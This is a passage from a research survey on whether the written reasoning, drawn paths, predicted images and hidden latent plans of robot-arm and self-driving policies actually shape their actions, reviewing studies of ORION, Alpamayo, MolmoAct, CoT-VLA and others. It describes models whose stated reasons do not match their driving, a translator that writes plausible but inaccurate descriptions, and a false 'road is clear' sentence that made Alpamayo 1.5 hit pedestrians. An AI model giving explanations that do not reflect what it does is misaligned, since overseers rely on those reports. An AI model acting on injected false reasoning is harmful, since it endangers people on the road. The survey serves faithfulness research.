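The most likely explanation is that DeepThinkVLA's text matters mainly when the image and the instruction don't already settle the goal. In the Stanford experiments, the instruction was always a genuine request for the task, so the arm didn't need its reasoning. The Melbourne researchers removed the correct instruction in a scene that allowed ten different tasks, so the arm had only its reasoning to indicate which task to do. Yin and colleagues' tests also fit this explanation, since placeholders did no harm when the instruction was correct, and random text did most of its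 damage on LIBERO-Goal.

One result in the Melbourne study doesn't quite fit. The arm still lost 20.8 points on LIBERO-Goal when its reasoning contained wrong names, even though the instruction was correct and enough to identify the goal. Wrong text can evidently interfere with how the arm follows a correct instruction, at least where the image doesn't help to decide between them.

The mix of tasks explains some of the remaining disagreement. If the drops in success that *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* reports for the four suites held for the mix of suites in the 1,509 LIBERO-Plus episodes, wrong object names would lower success by about eight points. In the 100 episodes of *When Reasoning Helps Action*, the effect of changing the object names was between a five-point drop and a seven-point gain, so an eight-point drop lies just outside that range. The Stanford researchers don't say which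 suites the 100 episodes came from, but the two results would be compatible if few were from LIBERO-Goal.

The edits also differed. The Melbourne program changed every object name in the reasoning, while the Stanford researchers changed one kind of claim at a time and left a chunk's text alone if it contained no such claim. The policies may have differed too. The Stanford researchers used the version of DeepThinkVLA trained with reinforcement learning, while the Melbourne researchers specify only the "released checkpoint", the saved copy that Yin and colleagues published. In their joint-limit tests, removing the text had similar effects before and after reinforcement learning, but they don't report the same comparison for wrong text.

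None of this explains the results with nonsense text. Random text lowered success by 11.7 points in Yin and colleagues' tests and by 36.6 on LIBERO-Goal alone. In the Stanford study, the effect of gibberish ranged from a one-point drop to a nine-point gain. The Melbourne researchers found random tokens less harmful than swapped object names, which lowered success by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal. The three groups may have used different kinds of nonsense, and random text that happens to name objects on the table could do more harm than text that doesn't. Until someone tests the same edits on one copy of the policy, suite by suite, it is unclear why nonsense affected the same arm so differently.

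## What happens when a driving model's reasoning is changed

A driving model's action is a path along the road, so researchers can edit a sentence of the model's reasoning and measure in metres how much the path changes. Much of this work concerns ORION, a 2025 research model trained on data from the CARLA simulator, and NVIDIA's Alpamayo models. Both write text before they plan a path, but they differ in how the text feeds into the plan.

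### How ORION and Alpamayo turn text into a path

Before each plan, ORION answers three questions by describing the scene, listing the important objects and their positions, and recommending an action with a justification. Its language model then processes these answers with the camera images and a planning prompt, and condenses them all into a *planning token*, a set of numbers inside the model. The component that draws the path receives this token but not the text, so the answers can affect the path only through the token.

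Alpamayo writes a single sentence, such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side of our lane". A separate action component then produces the path by starting from random numbers and refining them over several rounds. In each round, it can attend to the internal values the language model computed for the images and for every word of the sentence. A word such as "stop" in the sentence and a pedestrian in the image can therefore both affect the path fairly directly.

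Alpamayo R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 share this design, but NVIDIA gave version 1.5 further reinforcement learning, partly to make its driving match its text. Nguyen and colleagues say version 1.5 also has a stronger language model and more training data, while Manalu and colleagues describe the extra reinforcement learning as the only difference.

### How often the text and the driving agreed

Nguyen and colleagues at Uber ran all three models in CARLA. Each drive had one thing to react to: a pedestrian, a stopped car, a traffic light or a stop sign. Three language models labelled the text by majority vote, and their labels almost always matched a person's on a sample of 200.

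The researchers classified both the text and the car's planned change of speed as accelerating, holding speed or slowing down. An ambiguous phrase or speed change could belong to two classes, and they counted the text and the action as agreeing if they shared a class. They averaged the results over each metre of road so that a long wait at a red light wouldn't dominate the score.

More than 20 metres from the target, every model's actions matched its text at least 72% of the time. The table shows how often they matched at shorter distances.

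| Scenario | ORION, 10–20 m | ORION, under 10 m | Alpamayo 1.5, 10–20 m | Alpamayo 1.5, under 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in the car's lane | 82% | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 94% | 92% | 56% | 47% |
| Stopped car in the lane | 92% | 90% | 13% | – |
| Stopped car in the next lane | 100% | 98% | 82% | 52% |
| Red light | 83% | 77% | 67% | 96% |
| Green light | 84% | 88% | 55% | 50% |
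| Stop sign | 74% | 76% | 100% | 95% |

ORION's actions matched its text more often than Alpamayo's did overall, though not for stop signs or for pedestrians in its lane. Nguyen and colleagues attribute Alpamayo's low scores to timing. The car starts to slow early and is crawling well before it reaches the obstacle, while the instruction in the text is still to slow down.

The measure may also score Alpamayo too low. At speeds of 2 to 4 metres per second, the two Alpamayo models planned to change speed by no more than 10% in all but one of 4,542 readings. With changes that small, text about slowing down counts as agreeing with the plan if the planned speed is slightly below the current speed, and as disagreeing if it is slightly above. A low score at these speeds is therefore weak evidence that the car was acting against its text.

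ORION's text was also much less accurate. With a pedestrian in the lane 10 to 20 metres ahead, it mentioned the pedestrian only 25% of the time, against 76% for Alpamayo 1.5. In the same scenario, it invented objects in 50% to 72% of cases, depending on the distance, against 17% to 19% for Alpamayo 1.5. ORION's figure excludes a phantom car that it regularly reports 30 metres ahead. Within 10 metres of a red light, it got the colour right in only 54% of its mentions. Nguyen and colleagues inspected 126 sets of ORION's answers by hand and found that 14.3% contradicted themselves. For Alpamayo, the rate was below 0.2%.

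### Replacing ORION's text

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether ORION acts on its reasoning text by replacing that text when the road was empty and keeping every other input the same. As a control, they re-inserted the model's own text, which moved ORION's path by less than two millimetres.

The table shows how each replacement changed the distance ORION planned to cover in the next three seconds, averaged over nine runs on a city street.

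| Replacement text | Change in planned distance |
|---|---|
| A pedestrian is blocking the lane, so stop | +0.19 m |
| The light is red, so stop | +0.22 m |
| The road is clear, so accelerate | +0.17 m |
| ORION's own text from a moment when it braked | −0.43 m |
| The same text with its words shuffled | −0.42 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated to the same length | −0.82 m |
| "Depicts" three times in each answer | +0.23 m |
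| "Depicts" 150 times in each answer | −3.72 m |

Warnings about a pedestrian or a red light made ORION plan to drive slightly farther. With the pedestrian warning in place throughout, the simulated car averaged 8.2 metres per second instead of 6.5.

The text that did slow ORION down describes a clear street with one car in the distance and recommends keeping the current speed. Nguyen and colleagues chose it because ORION had braked after writing it. In their main comparison, this text shortened the planned path by 0.437 metres and a shuffled copy shortened it by 0.429. At many steps, changing the list of objects and the recommendation didn't alter the effect, but changing the opening description of the street did. Repeating "depicts", a word ORION uses in every scene description on that route, had nearly twice the effect of the original text.

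ORION's path clearly depends on the length of its reasoning text and on particular words in it, but there is no sign that the meaning matters.

Manalu and colleagues found much the same with recorded scenes from real roads. Deleting ORION's text moved its path 0.18 metres more than a paraphrase did. Rewriting the recommended action as its opposite moved the path no more than a paraphrase did. However, a blunter negation, written from a template, moved it by 0.11 metres.

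### Replacing Alpamayo's text

Alpamayo 1.5 changed its plan in the direction described in the text. On the same city street, the sentence "Stop for the stationary car in the lane because it is blocking the lane" shortened its two-second plan by 0.39 metres. A matching sentence about a pedestrian shortened it by 0.35 metres, and one telling the car to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres.

These effects on single plans add up when the car drives with the false text inserted at every step. After 5.9 seconds, the car had travelled 20.1 metres less (about a third of the route) with the text about a stationary car, and 14.9 metres less with the pedestrian text. The text about accelerating made no detectable difference on this route, but it did on a suburban one. There, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four ordinary trials while it generated text about speed bumps and animals that didn't exist.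 When Nguyen and colleagues replaced that text with the instruction to accelerate, the car finished the route every time.

Alpamayo R1's plans changed in the same directions but much less. The text about a car shortened its two-second plan by 0.07 metres, and the text about a pedestrian shortened it by 0.04 metres.

When given the false text "road is clear", Alpamayo 1.5 hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the centre of the road in three out of four. It still stopped for a car filling the lane. With its own text, it always stopped.

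Nguyen and colleagues conclude that text can override what the cameras show if the obstacle is inconspicuous. But a pedestrian in the centre of the road is fairly conspicuous. Alpamayo may instead recognise pedestrians in CARLA less reliably than cars, and four trials per position are too few to tell which explanation is right. Alpamayo's text is informative because its driving depends on the text, but that dependence also allows a false sentence to cause a crash. ORION largely avoids this danger because it doesn't respond to what its text means.

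Because CARLA lies outside Alpamayo's training conditions, these effect sizes are only upper limits. Manalu and colleagues also tested the models on 349 real driving events in the input format Alpamayo was built for. Reversing the decision in Alpamayo 1.5's text moved the path 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did, while deleting the text moved it only half a centimetre more than a paraphrase. ORION showed the opposite pattern. The effect of meaning was moderate, though, at 19% of the effect of blanking out the cameras.

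Alpamayo R1 was less consistent. Reversing its decision moved its path by 0.48 metres, but negating the decision moved it by only 0.10 metres, and replacing it with one from another scene moved the path by 0.07 metres. These distances don't show which way the car went. The simulator tests and the Stanford study of TRUST show that more clearly.

### Driving from speed and recent path

A driving model could also ignore its reasoning and plan from the car's own speed and recent path. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) argue in *More Than Meets the Eye?* that driving models rely mainly on this information and generate reasoning as a by-product. They call this the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis.

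To test it, they built DriveMind, a set of about 50,000 examples from nuPlan, a collection of real-world driving recordings. Each example keeps the camera images, the car's current state, its recent path and its navigation goal separate, so researchers can remove any of them. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning. It received a description of the scene and the path the human driver then took, and had to explain that path. The reasons are therefore post-hoc explanations, like those in the robot-arm data.

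Song and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL on different parts of the data. The table gives their nuPlan driving scores over a three-second horizon, with higher scores being better. The open-loop score compares single plans with recorded driving, while the closed-loop score comes from a test in which the car's own movements determine where it is next.

| Version of the model | Open loop | Closed loop |
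|---|---|---|
| All inputs, with reasoning | 92.6 | 92.4 |
| All inputs, no reasoning | 92.6 | 92.6 |
| No images, no reasoning | 92.9 | 92.5 |
| With reasoning, but no recent path | 82.8 | 87.9 |
| With reasoning, but no recent path or current state | 57.7 | 81.3 |
| With reasoning, but no recent path, state or navigation goal | 54.6 | 79.2 |

Leaving out the reasoning made no difference to performance, and neither did leaving out both the reasoning and the images. Removing the information about the car itself seriously hurt performance, although less in closed loop than in open loop. The same pattern appeared with a second general-purpose model and with OmniDrive. Reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate positions, accurate speeds and use of a reasoning format didn't improve the reasoning version's score.

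The blind model can't react to a pedestrian because it has no camera input. It still scores as well as the others, so the test must contain few moments where a reaction decides the score. For most three-second stretches of road, continuing as before is nearly right. The results are good evidence that a high driving score can't establish that a model uses its reasoning, but they don't show what effect the reasoning would have in a harder scene.

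Manalu and colleagues object that comparing separately trained models can't show whether a particular model depends on what it has written. That objection applies to the table above, but Song and colleagues also edited the text written by a single trained model. They replaced its stated decision with an incompatible one from another scene, and its scores stayed at 92.4 and 92.2. This supports their hypothesis for this model, but they compared overall scores rather than the model's paths with and without the edit, so they might have missed small changes in path.

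The attention measurements fit the hypothesis less well. While the model was generating its path, 27% of the last layer's attention went to the car's state, recent path and navigation goal, 19% to the reasoning and under 2% to the images. In the middle layers, the reasoning received more attention than the information about the car. Attention is weak evidence of influence, but these figures don't suggest that the model ignored its reasoning.

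Song and colleagues also propose a quick probe for other models. They add a false sideways speed to the description of the car's state, equal to a fraction δ of its forward speed *v*, and measure how far the end of the planned path moves. They then compute

relative deviation = average of ‖**p** − **p̃**‖ / (δ × *v* × *T*),

where **p** and **p̃** are the endpoints before and after the change and *T* is the length of the plan in seconds. The denominator is the distance that the false speed would carry the car sideways. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second, the plan covers three seconds and δ is 0.1. The false speed is then one metre per second, which would carry the car three metres. A score of 0 means that the path didn't change, and a score of 1 means that the endpoint moved by the full three metres.

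In the version trained with both reasoning and reinforcement learning, a δ of 0.02 moved the endpoint by 0.55 metres and gave a score of 1.00. A δ of 0.1 moved the endpoint by 5.89 metres and gave a score of 2.17, meaning the model reacted more than twice as strongly as the false speed justified. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model without this training, scored 1.35 at the same setting.

In a second version of the probe, the researchers mirrored the car's recent path, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every case they inspected by hand, the model still wrote correct reasons for a left turn but planned a right turn.

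The mirrored-path probe is more convincing than the sideways-speed probe because the text and the false history point in opposite directions and the car follows the history. The sideways-speed probe shows only that a model relies heavily on its stated speed. Such a model could still brake whenever its text mentions a pedestrian, so a high score on this probe doesn't establish that the text has no influence.

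### Which objects matter to a car

A stated reason can only be right about the road if the model can tell the objects that affect a car from those that happen to be nearby. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, tested this on 850 recorded scenes. They sorted the visible objects in each scene into three groups:

- *Active* objects affect the car now. If the object had been absent for the previous two seconds, the car's speed, acceleration or heading would have been different.
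- *Dormant* objects don't affect the car yet but could within half a second, like a pedestrian who may step off the kerb.
- *Distractors* are visible but irrelevant, like a van parked off to one side.

Claude Opus 4.6 drafted these labels, and human reviewers corrected 46% of the usable drafts. Nine in ten corrections changed an object's group, most often because the draft had named a distractor as a cause. Developers use similar models to write the reasons that driving models learn from. If those reasons contain the same mistake, a driving model may learn to cite distractors as causes.

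Chembu and colleagues used the labels to make 7,285 questions, such as whether the car would still have driven on if the green light had been red. They also made 1,000 reference paths showing where the car should go after such a change. They described the changes in words and did not alter the camera images.

Thirteen models took the test, ten of them built for driving. The best, NVIDIA's general-purpose model Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Four driving models did worse than guessing. ORION answered 57.3% correctly, but two language models graded its explanations at an average of only 0.19 out of 2.

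Training for driving seems to have made the models worse at these questions. Chembu and colleagues compared driving models with general-purpose models built on the same language model. OpenREAD scored 2.3 percentage points lower than its general-purpose counterpart, and Alpamayo 1.5 scored 33.7 points lower, at 36.9%. They attribute the difference in losses to the rewards used in training. Losses were largest where the reward tied reasoning to ordinary driving paths and smallest where it graded answers separately. Their main evidence is a nine-point gap between two models that share a language model, but such models can differ in other ways too. Alpamayo's score also counts unusable answers as wrong, so part of its drop may come from a lost ability to answer in the required format rather than from worse reasoning about causes.

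On average, the driving models scored 6.8 points higher on questions about active objects than on questions about distractors, because they tended to mistake conspicuous but irrelevant objects for causes. The general-purpose models scored 6.5 points higher on the distractor questions.

Across the 13 models, answering questions correctly was only weakly related to predicting the path accurately, with a correlation of about −0.1 between correct answers and path error. UniDrive-VLA predicted the recorded paths best, with an average error of 0.68 metres, but came seventh on the questions. When a question changed the scene, most models either overreacted or kept to the path they had planned for the original scene.

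These results test the models' knowledge of traffic. The correct answers describe the human-driven car in the recording, so a model can answer a question about that car incorrectly and still correctly identify what changed its own path.

Chembu and colleagues ran one test of the models' own reasoning, replacing the text with rationales that called for incompatible manoeuvres. Alpamayo 1.5's path never changed, which conflicts with the results from the simulator and from the 349 real events. But the test used a single scene, where the camera images or the car's recent movement may have determined the path. It shows that Alpamayo's text can have no effect in a particular scene, but does little to weaken the evidence that the text matters in others.

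### Why agreement gave the wrong ranking

ORION's driving agreed with its text more often than Alpamayo 1.5's did, but depended less on what the text meant. Manalu and colleagues found the same reversal with AutoVLA, a model that writes its reasoning and then its path as one sequence of tokens. When a model's text said left or right, they checked on which side the planned path ended. They also edited the text, and the last two columns of the table give the effect of each edit beyond that of a paraphrase, as a share of the effect of blanking out the cameras.

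| Model and recordings | Path ended on the stated side | Effect of reversing the decision | Effect of deleting the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 8% | 19% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | 10% | 26% |
| Alpamayo R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 15% | 7% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 19% | 0.2% |

AutoVLA's stated reasoning agrees with its driving far more often than any other model's, while Alpamayo's agrees no more often than chance. But reversing the decision in the reasoning changes Alpamayo's driving more than AutoVLA's, so the two tests rank the models' reasoning in opposite orders of trustworthiness.

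AutoVLA's reasoning and planned actions may agree so often because they share the same inputs. The model receives a driving instruction along with its images, so when the instruction is to turn left, it can write "left" and plan a left turn without either affecting the other.

Agreement can be low even when the text influences the path, because agreement compares the text with one path, while influence is the difference between two paths. If the text is "nudge left" on a road that bends right, it may move the path half a metre to the left of where it would otherwise have gone, but the path still ends well to the right and counts as a contradiction. A nudge around a parked truck may also be over before the path ends. Both problems are likely to affect Alpamayo, whose text often describes small nudges. Its paths ended in almost the same place on average whether the text contained "left" or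 "right", with medians one centimetre apart for version 1.5.

Some of the disagreement is probably real. Manalu and colleagues erased the objects the models had named, and the new text consistently stopped mentioning them, but the new path didn't always follow the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's text switched from nudging right around a truck to nudging left, but its path hardly changed.

A model's design determines whether its text can influence the path, but not whether the path will depend on what the text means. The paths of AutoVLA and the models trained on DriveMind can depend on any word the model has written, yet reversing or replacing their stated decisions had little effect. ORION's compression into one token may reduce the text's influence further, but testing that would require comparing the same model with and without the compression.

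Training seems to matter more than design. Alpamayo R1 and 1.5 have the same design, but version 1.5 responds more strongly and consistently to the meaning of its reasoning. The most likely reason is the reinforcement learning that rewarded driving in line with the text, although the stronger language model and extra data that Nguyen and colleagues mention may also have contributed.

In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) inserted pedestrians and cars into the paths of Alpamayo 1.5 and its successor, Alpamayo 2, and replaced the models' reasoning text with an order to stop at once. The order raised the share of collision-free plans by 7 to 15 percentage points for Alpamayo 1.5, but none of the texts they tried changed Alpamayo 2's share by more than 2.6 points.

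## Drawn paths, predicted images and unwritten plans

The instruction "nudge right" gives the direction of a movement but not its size. A robot arm hanging a mug on a hook needs much more detail, so some research groups have the policy draw its plan or generate an image of it before acting. Others keep the plan as numbers inside the model.

A policy that draws a path or predicts an image before acting follows the same two steps as one that writes text. It samples the path or image *v* from π(*v* | *o*, *g*), then samples an action from π(*a* | *o*, *v*, *g*). The action may not depend on *v*, just as it may not depend on written text, so paths and images need the same test of editing *v* and checking whether the action changes.

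### A path drawn on the camera image

MolmoAct is an open robot-arm policy from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. As Lee, Duan and colleagues explain in *MolmoAct Action Reasoning Models that can Reason in Space* (2025), it takes a camera image and an instruction and generates its output in three stages:

1. **Depth.** It outputs 100 tokens, each from a set of 128, which together encode a coarse map of how far away each part of the scene is.
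2. **Path.** It outputs up to five points on the image. The first marks the gripper's current position, and the others mark its predicted positions at evenly spaced moments until the end of the task.
3. **Action.** It outputs the movement as tokens, much as OpenVLA does.

Software can turn the depth tokens into a depth map and draw the points as a line over the camera image. Both are renderings of tokens that the model also uses as input when it computes the movement. Lee and colleagues describe the paths as "an explainable view into the model's decision-making".

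To make the training paths, the researchers used an image model to locate the gripper in every frame of a recording, then linked its later positions. The path therefore shows what the arm did next. Like the movement labels in embodied chain-of-thought, it matches the movement in the training data by construction, but it also shows the arm's direction, so using it can help the model predict the movement.

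Lee and colleagues tested whether a person could redirect the arm by drawing a new path. They put a clean bowl and a dirty bowl in front of it and gave the ambiguous instruction "pick up the bowl". MolmoAct predicted a path to one bowl, and a user then sketched a path to the other on the image. For comparison, the researchers tried to redirect MolmoAct and π0-FAST with instructions worded by ten participants.

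They ran 15 trials with each method. An attempt scored 0.5 for moving towards the right bowl, 0.85 for grasping it and 1 for lifting it. The 75% "success rate" they report for the drawn path is the average of these scores. The table gives the counts behind it, worked out from their trial-by-trial results.

| Method | Moved towards the right bowl | Grasped it | Lifted it | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
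| MolmoAct, drawn path | 14 | 9 | 7 | 75% |
| MolmoAct, new wording | 9 | 4 | 2 | 41% |
| π0-FAST, new wording | 4 | 0 | 0 | 13% |

The arm lifted the right bowl in fewer than half of the drawn-path trials. But the first column is the most relevant to whether the drawing directs the arm, and there the drawn path worked 14 times out of 15. The comparison with language is less fair because some wordings were unclear, such as "pick up the bowl further".

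However, the user's line didn't replace the path that MolmoAct generates. The software painted it onto the camera image, and the model then output its action directly, without depth tokens or a path of its own. If *I* is the image, *T* the instruction and τ′ the user's path, the experiment measured

p(*a* | *I* with τ′ painted on it, *T*).

To test the model's own plan, the researchers would have to let it write its depth tokens *d*, overwrite the points it generates next, and leave the image clean:

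p(*a* | *I*, *T*, *d*, do(τ = τ′)).

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that steering by drawing doesn't use the model's spatial reasoning. They also trained MolmoAct specifically to follow painted lines, with more than ten million examples that paired a painted image with the movement that followed. Half of the bowl demonstrations took different routes to the same bowl, to teach the model how lines relate to movements. The experiment is good evidence that a painted line works as a command, but it doesn't show how much the arm's movement depends on the path the model generates itself.

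The experiment also had no trials that gave the ambiguous instruction without a line. To conclude that the arm would have gone to the first bowl without the line, we have to assume that it follows its own path, which is the point in question.

### A picture of the next step

CoT-VLA (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a model from NVIDIA, Stanford and MIT, predicts an image instead of a path. It takes the current camera image and the instruction and generates a small picture of the scene a number of frames later. It then computes ten movements from the current image, the instruction and the predicted picture. The arm carries them out, the camera takes a new image, and the process repeats.

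During training, the model learned to compute movements from the real later frame in each recording. That frame shows where the arm ended up, which reveals much of the movement, so training strongly favors using it. In operation, the model has only its own predicted frame, which may be blurred or wrong.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether better pictures would help on two unfamiliar tasks, such as moving a green scallion to a book with an apple on its cover. For each task, they recorded one demonstration and used its frames in place of the model's predicted pictures. Success rose from 20% to 60% on one task and from 0% to 40% on the other. Each task had five trials per condition, so the combined total rose from one success in ten to five in ten. If the pictures made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in seven.

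This is the visual equivalent of correcting a robot's written reasoning. The result suggests that CoT-VLA uses its pictures, but a test with wrong pictures would be more informative. With a scallion and a cauliflower on the table, a researcher could ask for the scallion but insert a picture of the gripper holding the cauliflower. If the arm went to the cauliflower, it would be following the picture. A picture with its pieces rearranged could serve as a control, as shuffled words do for text. Zhao and colleagues include neither test in their main experiments.

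On the two LIBERO suites tested, the full model outperformed versions trained without predicted pictures. As with written reasoning, learning to predict pictures may have improved the model's use of the camera image, so the gain doesn't establish that the arm follows each picture.

An image's quality is a poor guide to its usefulness for control. SUSIE, an earlier system with separate components for goal images and actions, produced better-looking images than CoT-VLA but did worse in all four categories of a real-arm test. With objects at varying heights, for example, SUSIE scored 10% and CoT-VLA scored 60%. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of image quality.

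*dVLA* (2025) describes another policy, which generates both a picture of a subgoal and written reasoning before it acts. If the picture shows the left gripper holding a cup and the text describes the right gripper holding it, at least one of them is wrong. But if they agree, that may only mean that both came from the same interpretation of the scene. To learn which of them the arm follows, researchers would have to make them conflict, as the Melbourne team did with DeepThinkVLA's instruction and reasoning.

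### A rough movement before the final one

In *ACoT-VLA*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that words and pictures are indirect ways to guide a movement, so their policy plans with a rough version of the movement itself. A vision-language model first processes the image and instruction. One component then uses the model's internal values to refine random numbers into a coarse sequence of actions. A second component extracts hidden features from the same values. The final action component combines these features with the coarse sequence.

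An engineer could plot the coarse sequence and see part of what the action component receives. But the hidden features also carry information from the scene that affects the movement. If the coarse sequence leads to the soup and the hidden features favour the butter, the plot alone can't show where the arm will go.

The training method probably encourages the action component to rely on the coarse sequence. Because the predicted sequences were unstable during training, Zhong and colleagues supplied sequences from the recordings instead. These were always right, so training did little to teach the component to discount wrong ones. In operation, it receives predicted sequences, which may be wrong.

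The policy averages a 98.5% success rate on LIBERO, compared with 96.9% for π0.5, the model it builds on. That score doesn't separate the effects of the two routes, but researchers could do so by swapping the coarse sequences of two tasks while keeping the hidden features fixed, then swapping the features while keeping the sequences fixed.

Even if the arm always follows its coarse sequence, that sequence can explain only the general direction of the final movement, not why the robot chose that direction.

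### Comparing a path with the movement

A drawn path is easier to check than a sentence. To compare the Stanford researchers' measurements of finger motion with DeepThinkVLA's text, someone had to decide which words count as an intention to grasp. A path needs no such interpretation. If **p**ᵢ is a planned point and **q**ᵢ is where the gripper was at the corresponding moment, the average error over *L* points is

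error = (1/*L*) × Σ ‖**p**ᵢ − **q**ᵢ‖.

MolmoAct divides the width of the image into 256 steps. If the image covers 77 cm of the table at the distance of the bowl, each step is about 3 mm, so a gripper that passes 20 steps to the left of its planned point is about 6 cm off. An operator may not need to calculate the error, because a line that ends at the wrong bowl is visible before the arm gets there.

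The conversion to centimetres depends on the distance from the camera, and MolmoAct's path contains no depth. Lee and colleagues found that the arm often followed a painted line across the image but moved imprecisely towards or away from the camera. A gripper could match its path on the screen and still miss the bowl. The path also runs to the end of the task, while the fine-tuned versions of the policy predict only eight movements at a time. A fair comparison would use only the part of the path that those eight movements cover.

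A small error still measures only agreement, and a path doesn't include the reason for the plan. A line to the dirty bowl doesn't show whether the policy chose that bowl because it was dirty, because it was closer, or because most of the training demonstrations began on that side. If the line curves around a cup, the policy may be avoiding the cup or repeating a curve that was common in the demonstrations. Removing the cup and generating a new path would help distinguish these two explanations, just as removing a pedestrian helps test a driving model's stated reason.

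A predicted image contains more detail, but it cannot show which details matter. If it shows a mug in the gripper, a spoon beside it and a lamp in the background, a viewer will naturally focus on the mug, but the policy may have used the edge of the table to position the gripper.

### Pictures made only for the viewer

Some pictures of a policy's workings play no part in controlling the robot. The most familiar is an *attention heat map*, which colours the parts of an image according to the weight the model gives them when it computes an output. These are the weights *w* in the sum that describes how a trace can reach an action. A bright patch over a mug does not by itself show that the arm moved because of the mug.

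As with text, the values at a bright spot in an attention map may include information from elsewhere in the input. The language model in the main version of MolmoAct has 28 layers with 28 sets of attention weights in each, so there are 784 possible maps for every token it generates. Whoever makes the figure has to select or average them, and different choices may highlight different objects.

The parts of an image that get the most attention may also not be the ones that most influence the robot's movement, as seems to have been the case in Song and colleagues' driving model, so a heat map needs its own test. A researcher can cover the bright patch, cover an equally large dull patch in a separate run, and compare how much each change affects the movement. If the bright patch is a mug and the dull one is blank table, the map has identified something important if covering the mug shifts the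 gripper's path by 8 cm and covering the table shifts it by 1 cm, but not if both shift it by 1 cm. The researcher can also make the same map with a model whose weights have been scrambled. If the two maps look much the same, the original probably reflects the picture's contrast or layout more than anything the policy learned.

Human approval can't replace such tests. Lee and colleagues had people compare paths that several models drew on 30 images from the internet, and MolmoAct's paths won more support than those of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. The more than 1,000 votes are evidence that MolmoAct draws plausible paths for an instruction, but no robot moved in the comparison, so they can't show whether the paths guide a robot's actions.

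### Plans in hidden numbers

Both text and images take time to generate. CoT-VLA must generate 256 image tokens before acting, which makes it about seven times slower than acting directly. *Fast-ThinkAct* (2026) reports that the three-billion-parameter version of ThinkAct, a policy that writes out its reasoning, takes about 5.7 seconds per response. Fast-ThinkAct takes 0.8 seconds at the same size.

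It saves most of that time by replacing the written reasoning with six *latent tokens*, which are lists of numbers that the model generates and then uses as input without converting them into words. During training, a "teacher" version of the model writes several pieces of reasoning for each example. These are scored, and a "student" learns to compress the better ones into the six tokens. The student reached 89.7% on LIBERO, compared with 83.1% for ThinkAct. Versions with one, 30 or 100 latent tokens did worse.

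Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, give a second reason for leaving words out. A written step such as "put the socks in the basket" covers many action chunks, so it is only loosely related to the movement the robot needs now. Their policy generates up to two hidden "thoughts" for every 16 movements and never turns them into text.

To make these thoughts useful beyond the model that produced them, the researchers added a second copy of the model to the training. The copy's weights are a running average of the first model's weights. It receives the image, the instruction and the first model's thoughts, and has to predict the correct movements. This is a stricter requirement than improving the first model's own actions, but the copy could still predict the movements well from the image and instruction while making little use of the thoughts.

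The researchers tested versions of the policy on LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects, positions, wording and goals of LIBERO tasks. The full policy succeeded 64.0% of the time, compared with 60.6% for a version without thoughts and 60.5% for a version that had thoughts but no second copy in training, so the thoughts brought no overall gain without the second copy. Because the researchers trained each version separately, these results can't show how much the full policy depends on its thoughts at any given moment.

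Wu, Matsushima and Ota also plotted the hidden thoughts as points in two dimensions. In one trial, a robot was reaching for green socks on its left when someone threw them to its right. The points first followed the pattern from trials with socks on the left, then moved towards the pattern for socks on the right. The thoughts evidently changed with the position of the socks, but so did the camera image, and the arm could have responded to the image alone. The researchers call similar plots from simulated tasks "diagnostic rather than mechanistic proofs". They could directly test whether the thoughts affect the arm by inserting thoughts from a trial with socks on the left while the socks were on the right, and recording which way the arm went.

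### Translating a hidden plan into words

Some developers train a translator so that people can still read a hidden plan. Fast-ThinkAct's translator, called a verbalizer, is a small language model that turns the six latent tokens into a paragraph. Of the three causal arrangements, this is the one where the text is beside the action, because both depend on the latent tokens and the text can't affect the movement.

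According to the paper's supplement, the translator sometimes produces "plausible but inaccurate descriptions". One reason is that neither stage of its training compared its descriptions with what the arm did. In the first stage, the translator learned to reproduce the teacher's highest-scoring reasoning from the student's latent tokens. In the second, it helped train the student to produce tokens that favour good reasoning over bad.

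One sample translation answers a question about whether a room is on the ground floor. The teacher's long reasoning ends in the wrong answer, while the student's shorter translation is correct that the view from the window suggests a higher floor. The translation is a better answer, but a small language model can also write a sensible sentence when its input contains only part of the reasoning.

Fast-ThinkAct can also show a path, which raises a similar problem. Five further tokens stand for points along the path. The visible points come from the final output of these tokens, while the action component uses their values from earlier layers. When the action component used the final output instead, success on LIBERO fell from 89.7% to 87.1%. The displayed path and the arm's movement therefore come from the same tokens, but the arm doesn't follow the displayed path.

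*DualCoT-VLA* (2026) links words and actions more closely. It trains some of the policy's hidden states so that a separate language model can predict written reasoning from them, and those same states guide the movement. The language model's weights stay fixed, so the hidden states have to supply whatever it couldn't predict without them. But a hidden state can hold a readable description of the soup in some of its numbers and the information that directs the arm in others.

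Researchers can first test whether a translation depends on the hidden plan by giving the translator latent tokens from another scene. Its text should change to fit that scene. If the translator writes "pick up the mug" for both scenes, it may be repeating a common phrase.

They would then have to test whether the translated content affects the movement. Suppose a policy's latent tokens translate as "pick up the soup" in one trial and "pick up the butter" in another. The researchers could insert each set, *z*, in the same scene with the same vague instruction and calculate

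effect = p(takes butter | do(*z* = butter tokens)) − p(takes butter | do(*z* = soup tokens)).

A large effect would show that the latent tokens help select the object and that the translation names it correctly. It wouldn't confirm the rest of the translation, because the swap changes everything in the tokens at once. If the translation adds "because it is closer", the researchers would also have to move the butter further away to test that reason. Probes of the policy's internal values could help locate the numbers that represent distance, so that an experiment could change them without changing the object.

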